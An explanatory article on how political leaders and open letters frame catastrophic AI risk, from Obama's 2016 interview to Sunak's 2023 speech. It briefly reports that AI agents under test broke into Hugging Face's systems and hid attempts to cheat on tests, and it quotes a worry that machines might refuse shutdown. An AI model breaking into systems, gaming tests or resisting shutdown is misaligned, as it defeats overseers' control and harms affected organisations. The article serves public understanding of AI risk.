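# What Political Leaders Say About AI and Catastrophic Risk Beyond Nuclear Weapons

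## How political leaders describe catastrophic harm from AI

On 22 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly for international oversight of AI. Less than an hour later, US President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also compared people who expect AI to kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

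Barack Obama spoke about the dangers of AI in 2016, and the subject became prominent worldwide after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of how African governments present AI. Most of what leaders say concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering expert questions in biology. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI. Some leaders fear that such models will help someone start a pandemic or attack a power grid. Others fear that people will lose control of the models, and a few think the whole discussion is overblown.

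### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people or does lasting, large-scale damage to society. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Every existential risk is also catastrophic, but most catastrophes would be much less severe than that. For example, a man-made epidemic that killed twenty million people would be one of the worst events in history, but humanity would survive it.

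Some warnings describe severe harm that falls short of ending humanity. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage. The Los Angeles Times, in *How AI could put humanity at risk*, noted that such attacks on electricity, water or banks could kill people without threatening humanity's survival. It also quoted experts who found the idea of bots overrunning the entire internet far-fetched.

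Politicians and the journalists who report on them use "existential" more loosely. Guterres urged the AI powers "to manage shared existential risks". The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) applied "existential threats" to the climate crisis, runaway AI and growing inequality. Inequality can do great damage, but few people expect it to cause human extinction. Readers therefore have to infer what a speaker means by the word from the outcome he describes.

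### Two routes to harm

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, says on a UN page that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users".

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The same research might have helped develop a vaccine, which is why such requests are hard to judge. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available means, such as an internet search. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, describes two kinds of uplift for chemical and biological weapons.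 AI could let non-experts make existing weapons, and it could help experts devise new ones. The experts also described cyberattackers already using AI to find weaknesses in software, write deceptive messages and power malware.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. The usual illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone tells a very advanced AI to make as many paper clips as possible and it turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories. The AI harms people because they are in the way of its goal, not out of malice.

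Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the failure must be. The UN panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term whenever people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is stricter, requiring that there be no clear path to regaining control, though it also counts cases where people give up control passively. The panel was writing about the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped those agents. The episode could count as a loss of control under the panel's definition but hardly under the Singapore one, so two politicians who disagree about whether loss of control has "already happened" may only be using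 different definitions.

The two routes call for different remedies. A company can reduce misuse by refusing dangerous requests or restricting who may use a model, but neither step helps much if the company cannot control what it has built. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, accordingly classifies biological, chemical and cyber risks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. Its third category, systemic risks, covers slower effects such as those on jobs. The two routes can also combine. The Singapore text mentions that someone may deliberately release a highly autonomous system and then be unable to regain control of it.

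### Why it matters who is speaking

Scientists can check another scientist's claim that AI could help someone build a weapon, but when a president makes that claim, people also want to know what the government will do next. A leader's words may commit a government directly. Trump announced in his September speech that American government documents would use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). Leaders also direct money. Boston Magazine's *President Obama Sat Down with MIT’s Joi Ito for Wired* reports that, in the 2016 interview in which he talked about AI, Obama said his administration had built a genetic database open to everybody instead of giving the money to Stanford or Harvard, which he accused of hoarding their samples.

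Rival governments listen as well. Two days before the speeches in New York, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, which Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were to consider at their summit. Because Bessent spoke for his government, this was an offer, whereas the same suggestion from an academic would have been only an idea. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, reported the proposal alongside Guterres's request that the leading AI countries share information on emerging risks. As Secretary-General, Guterres could convene governments and press them, but he had no ministry or budget with which to make them do it, so his warnings committed nobody until states took them up.

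A leader's warning also does not show that anyone has acted on it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, which draws on 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union, cautions that public framing can shape an agenda and define what counts as a policy problem without reflecting what governments carry out. What leaders say also depends on the occasion and audience, so a minister opening a technology fair will probably talk about growth.

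Some critics object to the whole subject because leaders have limited attention. They argue that talk of existential risk draws legislation towards hypothetical future systems and away from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this argument premise by premise and examines whether each supposed effect exists and whether talk of existential risk caused it. The large companies, for instance, probably owe their prominence to power and resources they already had. The paper also suggests that concern about extreme outcomes can strengthen the case for regulating now. That reply weakens the critics' general claim, but they could still be right about a particular country. To find out, one would have to look at what its legislature spent its time on.

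Bengio, Clare and colleagues publish their references and make no specific policy recommendations, whereas political leaders tend to ask for action based on briefings that the public has not seen. The briefings may be excellent, and a government may have good reasons to keep the details of a weapons test secret, but listeners then have to trust the speaker's summary.

### Five questions to ask of a statement

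1. What harm does the speaker name?
2. By what route would it come about: misuse, loss of control, or something else?
3. How likely does the speaker say it is?
4. On whose evidence does the claim rest?
5. What action does the speaker ask for?

Speakers often don't explain how AI would be controlled. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that Guterres had made AI sound like a science-fiction film and Trump had treated it as a non-issue, when the interesting debate was over "what mechanisms actually provide that control".

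The third question causes the most confusion. Calling something possible means only that nobody can rule it out. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. Calling an attack likely would require estimating how many people want to carry one out, how many would succeed with AI's help and how many would have succeeded anyway. Such estimates are weak for the gravest outcomes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls both the triggering conditions and the likelihood of catastrophic and existential risks uncertain. In discussing the Hugging Face break-in, the UN panel likewise neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

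A merely possible harm can still deserve a government's attention. Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He starts with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's own engineers put the figure nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation, his next example, has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude ceiling for the risk that people should accept from an AI that could threaten the species. The ceiling is hard to apply because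 he does not say what in AI would correspond to one flight.

Price considers the objection that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block any project by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He finds the objection reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those probabilities come from expert judgment, since there are no past cases to count, and experts disagree. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water" and that they help AI companies to recruit. Price grants that there are major figures on both sides but holds that the burden of proof still falls on those who would dismiss the danger. He gives a good reason to investigate a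 remote danger, but no reason to choose one policy over another. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

A speaker who compares AI to pandemics may mean several things. One is that AI could kill as many people as a pandemic, and another is that someone could use AI to start one. The speaker may also mean that governments should give AI the same priority as pandemics, as researchers and company heads said in a one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, or only that they should prepare for both in the same way. None of these meanings includes a probability, but listeners who lived through covid-19 know that pandemics can happen and may infer one from memory.

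### Barack Obama's interview with *Wired*, October 2016

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of the technology magazine *Wired* in his last months as president, and chose Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, for a White House conversation about AI. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated it, and the issue went online on 12 October, according to MIT News. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom worked, reproduced the two exchanges most directly about danger.

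Dadich asked about the fear, which he attributed to Bostrom and Elon Musk, that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. Obama first discussed specialised AI that does one job very well, which he considered the more immediate concern. He thought a program that maximised profits on the New York Stock Exchange was probably close, and that whoever had it first could bring down the market. He also said someone might direct a program to obtain nuclear codes and launch missiles. He had told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and had told them to worry instead about hostile states or groups breaking into systems.

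The harm Obama described therefore comes from people misusing AI, and he saw guarding against it as an extension of existing cybersecurity work, but against better-equipped attackers. His missile example isn't purely misuse, since a person gives the order but the program is dangerous, in his description, partly because it teaches itself.

Obama gave no figure for the likelihood and expressed his judgment mostly through the word "yet". Ito added that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI, able to do many kinds of intellectual work, within ten years. Ito thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and pull it when the moment came. That works if people notice in time and if the system runs somewhere they can unplug it. Ten years later, it looked less safe to assume that people would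 notice in time. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident concealed their attempts to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them. OpenAI still managed to stop them.

Obama said that conversations with his "top science advisers" had given him the impression that the all-purpose thinking machines of science fiction were still some way off. The blog Chorus.fm excerpted the passage in *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future*. Readers could not check what the advisers had told him or how far they agreed with one another.

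In the interview, Obama suggested that those who defend computer systems could learn from how public health services prepare for a pandemic. He said that he spent a lot of time worrying about pandemics and that walls were no use against them, which Boston Magazine took as a jab at Trump, then the Republican candidate. He was not saying that AI would cause a pandemic, or that it was as dangerous as one. The security expert Bruce Schneier shared the interview in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (2016), and one of his readers, Clive Robinson, doubted that a model designed for influenza would be much use in cybersecurity. His doubt is partly justified, because a human attacker can study the defences and pick the weakest hospital, which a flu virus cannot do even though it mutates. Early warning and a quick response would still help in either case.

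He wanted international action. Norms, protocols and means of verification for cybersecurity, and for AI in particular, were at an early stage, he said, and the blurred line between attack and defence made them harder to agree on. He thought the United States, which other countries saw as the leading cyberpower, should offer to restrain itself if they did the same. He named Russia, China and Iran as capable states that did not always share American values and norms, but said the United States would still have to raise the matter internationally.

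## Former leaders: Kissinger's essays and the joint letters of 2024 and 2025

Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, became interested in AI by chance at a conference in about 2015. He nearly skipped the session on it, but stayed because a speaker was describing a computer program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program, AlphaGo, later beat the best players in the world. Kissinger admitted that he had no technical competence, so he organised informal discussions with people in technology and the humanities, which left him more worried.

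### "How the Enlightenment Ends", 2018

The Atlantic published Kissinger's essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* in June 2018. He argued that the printing press had allowed evidence and individual reasoning to replace religious doctrine. The Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas, which print then spread. He thought AI had reversed that order, because the technology was already powerful and nobody had worked out a philosophy to guide it.

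Kissinger feared that AI would produce results nobody intended. He thought a machine was more likely to misread its instructions, because it lacked context, than to turn on its makers as in science fiction. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed to chat like a friendly 19-year-old girl, which produced racist and sexist messages instead. He asked whether small deviations of this kind could build up into catastrophic ones.

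Kissinger also wrote that AI might change how people think, even when it does exactly what they want. Go players used to play partly to learn strategies they could apply elsewhere in life, he wrote, but AlphaGo played only to win, and its victories changed the game for human players. He also wondered whether children should learn their values by talking to software.

Finally, AI might reach its goals without being able to explain how. Kissinger argued that societies have always had some way of explaining the world, whether religion, reason, history or ideology. If machines made important judgments by methods people could not follow, people would no longer be able to interpret the world they lived in.

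Kissinger called the gradual loss of human competence to AI his "most ominous concern". This would harm civilisation even if everyone were alive and well fed, and he describes no attack or epidemic. He compares humanity with the Incas because they could not understand the Spanish, not because so many of them died. The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, also took the essay to be about the end of the Age of Reason and the search for a new philosophy.

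Kissinger's argument is weak where he says that automation pursues goals people have set, whereas AI sets its own. People had given AlphaGo its goal of winning at Go, and the program only found new ways to reach it. His worry about explanation doesn't depend on this claim, because people may fail to understand a machine's methods even if they chose its goal.

Kissinger proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision for AI. He also complained that governments were more likely to study the uses of AI for security than its effect on the human condition, though within five years he was writing mostly about security.

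### The turn to arms control

At first Kissinger doubted that anyone could control AI weapons by agreement. He told an audience at MIT in February 2019 that countries would develop them in secret and gain from their rivals' ignorance, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). In *The Metamorphosis*, another Atlantic essay, he and two co-authors called the AI revolution unstoppable. By November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, he was calling AI the new frontier of arms control. He said that unless the leading powers limited it, there would be "a mad race for some catastrophe", as the columnist David Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. The following May, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that machines might soon be able to refuse to be shut off, which he based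 on the belief of "many genius scientists".

His fullest statement, written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, a few weeks before he died at the age of 100. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked whether AI would enable individuals or small groups to make viruses that could kill on a scale once reserved for great powers. They said that nobody could answer with confidence, but they thought the prospect of catastrophe serious enough for governments to act at once. Kissinger, whose earlier concern had been the decline of human reason, was now considering the possibility of millions of deaths.

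Kissinger and Allison based their nuclear comparison on how rivals behaved, not on any likeness between software and bombs. Washington and Moscow were racing each other, but neither wanted other states to acquire nuclear weapons. Each also feared that terrorists might steal the other's weapons, so they had reason to discuss how they guarded their arsenals. Once each could destroy the other even after being attacked, both accepted limits. Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China, which they called the only two AI superpowers, could find similar common interests.

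In 1946 the United States proposed that a UN authority should own all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison also argued that three proposals for AI would fail for the same reason: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governmental body. Each, they said, would require the leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and no great power had ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use against it.

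They conceded three differences between AI and nuclear weapons:

- Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of the bomb.
- AI is digital. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily observe how someone is using a model.
- AI advances too fast for negotiations that take decades.

The biggest weakness of their proposal is that AI is hard to observe. By their own account, nuclear limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. They wanted the president and Congress to set up a national commission, companies to test new models for extreme risks, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI in private. In the longer run they wanted an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. But they did not explain what its inspectors would inspect, or why it would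 succeed where Marcus's global body would fail. Perhaps they thought states would accept inspections more readily than a global authority.

### Replies to the nuclear comparison

The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises a political objection. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to keep advanced computing technology from China, so it would be asking Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while treating China as one of the places it must not spread to. This obstacle is real but probably not decisive, because Washington also restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, yet still signed treaties with it.

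Other critics point to the technology itself. A year before the Foreign Affairs essay, the American security think tank CNAS published *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which reports the sceptics' view that AI will be exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology that civilians develop. Unlike landmines and missiles, AI has many peaceful uses, so a ban on every military application is probably infeasible. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that several features of AI make it hard to control, but their view suggests that narrow limits may still work. They set out steps that governments could take now to give later agreements a better chance.

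Nuclear arms control, the model for these comparisons, has also weakened. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish foreign policy institute FIIA, argues that the pragmatism which led Cold War rivals to reduce their arsenals could also make the AI race safer. It also notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limits long-range weapons, in 2023. Allison (2024) still used the comparison, calling nuclear weapons the most recent analogous case.

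Part of what he and Kissinger asked for has happened. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi at the White House in September 2026. The international agency they asked for does not exist. The day before Xi's visit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke at the UN Security Council, where the United States opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

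Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, came out in November 2024, a year after his death. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Daniel S. Smith, who reviewed it for a Times of Israel blog, describes its vision as one of unprecedented abundance alongside significant risks. That is more hopeful than Kissinger's emphasis in 2018, when he wrote only one sentence about AI's benefits for medicine and clean energy.

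### The Elders' letter, February 2024

Nelson Mandela founded The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and UN officials. On 15 February 2024 they published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories called climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "existential" threats to all humanity, but wrote that they did not yet know how significant the risks from AI would be (The Elders, 2024). They called for a treaty on pandemics but did not connect pandemics with AI.

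News coverage was somewhat less cautious. *AI could pose 'grave danger' to the world, warns open letter* (Nunwick, 2024) applied the phrase "grave danger" to AI alone, although the signatories had used it to describe the state of the world in general.

The letter had an unusually large number of former leaders behind it. They included:

- Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico, Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil and Oscar Arias of Costa Rica, all former presidents
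- Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Helen Clark of New Zealand, Gordon Brown of the United Kingdom and Julia Gillard of Australia, all former prime ministers
- Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General.

Duncan (2024) reported in *Former world leaders call for long-view leadership on threats to humanity* that more than 130 politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs and investors had signed the 2024 joint letter by publication.

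On AI, the signatories asked governments to "start to build the global governance" that would keep it from becoming a runaway risk. The UN General Assembly took a step in that direction in 2025 by creating a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members issued a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The signatories did not specify an institution, its powers or a date, so it is impossible to say whether the panel meets their demand. Five of the former leaders later joined a separate declaration in which The Elders argued that AI safety should also cover social, political and economic effects.

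### The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

The next letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, does set a deadline. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. Two civil-society organisations launched it during the UN General Assembly. Its list of dangers begins with engineered pandemics, followed by disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people, security threats, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It also warns that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years. The letter therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, along with harms such as unemployment that don't necessarily involve either.

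The organisers count 11 former heads of state and ministers among more than 300 prominent supporters. Robinson and Santos signed again. Other signatories include Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru; Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy; and Yanis Varoufakis, a former finance minister of Greece. Ahmet Üzümcü had more directly relevant experience because he had run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors verify that states destroy their stocks.

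The obvious complaint is that the campaign is vague. It endorses no particular red line, and eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* observed that the letter suggested pathways but demanded no concrete next steps. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats must settle the definitions together. They offer examples, such as bans on deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction and on developing AI that nobody can shut down immediately once people lose control of it. Leaving the definitions open is a reasonable way to gather signatures from people who disagree about details. But it postpones the hardest work, since a company would need to know how much help with biology counts as help with a weapon.

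The organisers have a fuller answer on enforcement. A treaty would set common rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA would check compliance. The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention, among other treaties, as proof that rivals can agree on such things. That convention is a poor precedent for enforcement because it has no verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better one because its inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But they were checking physical material, so the problem Kissinger and Allison raised about counting software remains.

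After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries. They also say that the American vice-president, JD Vance, has supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his government's position at the UN. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, adopted the campaign's language and called for agreed red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification.

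The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. On 23 November 2026, with five weeks left, António Guterres was still asking governments to set up within the next year a framework for managing AI risks, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. In October about 400 scientists had asked more narrowly for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) contrasts this with the accord six companies had signed at the White House, which is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement.

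### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a text of about thirty words. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. An introductory note above the statement lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to threats to national security and possible human extinction.

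This text attracted security officials more than former heads of government. Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, signed it, as did Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. This was the third such text Robinson had signed. The Future of Life Institute announced that seven former members of Congress, from both parties, had also signed. So did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. By September 2026 the text had 134,015 signatures, compared with 2,672 for the Elders' letter.

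Some readers thought the idea absurd. Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, on a Spanish technology blog, compared it to prohibiting rain in Galicia. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, answered a more general objection by saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in full in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description is milder than the statement itself, which uses the word "prohibition". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered a better defence in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. He thought the statement was meant to make it widely known that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, and that this did not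 require a specific policy.

To enact the prohibition, a government would need to know what it covers. The statement's introduction describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release says "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold that a system could reach much sooner. The signatories also differ over what to forbid. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security official, said that nobody should unleash such a technology until its developers know it cannot escape human control. A rule against release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved.

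The condition about public support is easier to measure, though the organisers have overstated their evidence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 5% supported the unregulated status quo, which is a different question. The result closest to the statement is that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

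By late 2026, the prohibition had advocates, but no major government was willing to impose it. Miotti (2026) was still calling for it in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. A member of Congress was also calling for it in November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, and some of her colleagues have included it in bills.

### The five questions

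None of these texts gives a probability. Some of their evidence is easier for readers to check than the rest. Kissinger and Allison relied on two years of private conversations with technology leaders, whereas the red-lines organisers cite research papers and AI companies' own ratings of their models' biological risks.

| Text | Harm | Route | Likelihood | Evidence | Action sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
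| Kissinger, 2018 | People lose the ability to reason about their world | Reliance on AI, more than misuse or loss of control | No figure; he thought the change had begun | AlphaGo, Tay and his reading of history | A presidential commission |
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | Catastrophe, possibly from man-made viruses | Misuse and loss of control | Unknown, but serious enough to act | Talks with technology leaders; nuclear history | US–China talks, safety tests, later an international agency |
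| The Elders, 2024 | "Runaway" AI, not described further | Not stated | Unknown | None given for AI | A start on global governance |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Engineered pandemics, disinformation, unemployment and others | Misuse, loss of control and wider social effects | Rising; no figure | Expert warnings, research papers, company ratings | An enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 |
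| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Lost freedoms and livelihoods, up to extinction | Mainly loss of control | Possible; no figure | The concerns of experts | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it |

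## Rishi Sunak's speech of October 2023 and the Bletchley summit

Most of the people who signed those letters had left office and could only ask governments to act. Rishi Sunak was Britain's prime minister when he spoke about AI at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023. He had a budget, he was about to host the first global summit on AI safety, and his officials had just finished an analysis of the risks that drew partly on intelligence sources.

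### The speech

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with a hospital he had visited that morning, where staff were building a model to predict heart attacks, strokes or Parkinson's disease from a picture of someone's eyes. It would be easy to talk only about such opportunities, he said, but he owed people honesty about the risks. He named them in this order:

1. People could build chemical or biological weapons more easily with AI's help.
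2. Terrorists could use AI to cause more fear and destruction.
3. Criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse.
4. "In the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call superintelligence.

Every danger here except loss of control is a form of misuse. Loss of control is also the only danger whose likelihood Sunak described. For the others he said "could", so it is unclear whether he thought a biological attack was probable or barely possible.

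Sunak then quoted AI experts who had declared in May that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. He reassured his audience that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", said he did not want to be alarmist, and added that some experts thought it would never happen.

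Sunak argued for acting anyway because the consequences, however unlikely, would be incredibly serious, and because many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of them. His point about consequences is close to Price's argument that a big enough disaster is worth guarding against even if it is unlikely. His appeal to the developers is weaker. AI companies need investors and users to think their models are powerful, and this very probably influences what their executives say, as officials pointed out in the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), one of the papers that accompanied the speech.

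Sunak promised testing and funding but no new law. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. But he thought companies should not be "marking their own homework", so the government would examine their models itself. He had invited China to the summit because he thought no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

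### The headlines

The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed this comparison to Sunak in its headline, which also mentioned nuclear war. He had not said that the risks were on the same scale. The article reported that he wished to avoid alarm, but it replaced the words "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" with an ellipsis when quoting his warning about losing control.

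Other outlets treated the hedges differently. City AM's *No10* first reported that the government could not rule out an "existential threat" to humanity, and only later that the government's experts thought this highly unlikely. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, recalled that a scientist had called Sunak "Dr Death" during covid-19, and suggested that "Dr Doom" now fitted parts of his speech. By contrast, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with his advice that nobody need lose sleep.

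Sunak is partly responsible for the alarming versions of his speech. He read out a sentence about human extinction, and as prime minister he could expect it to make headlines whatever he said next.

### The sentence he quoted

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released the sentence on 30 May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

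A preamble explained that the text was short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and the Center wanted to open up discussion, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

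The sentence lists AI among the dangers that governments should work to reduce, but it gives no probability, even in its comparison with pandemics. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could sign it, and so could someone who thinks it is one in two. Readers therefore cannot tell from the sentence how worried the signatories were.

The confusion between priority and size began with the Center for AI Safety, which issued the sentence. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried the heading "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the risk's size. Five months later, a headline in The Independent attributed much the same claim to Sunak.

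Sunak gave no probability of an AI catastrophe, and he did not cite the survey of machine-learning researchers mentioned in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The median answer in that survey was a 5% chance of an outcome such as extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence before Sunak did, in her *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* to the European Parliament on 13 September. She used it to support a much broader programme. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's "number one priority" was that AI should develop in a human-centred, transparent and responsible way, and she wanted an international panel of experts like the one on climate change. Sunak proposed almost the same panel six weeks later.

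### What his officials thought likely

The government released three papers with the speech. None set out government policy, but Sunak said they provided "a stark warning". The government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, gives their publication date as 26 October, although the government's website gives 25 October.

The intelligence assessment is the most precise about likelihood. In the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, officials looked about 18 months ahead, left out military uses, and printed a scale that ties words to percentages:

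| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

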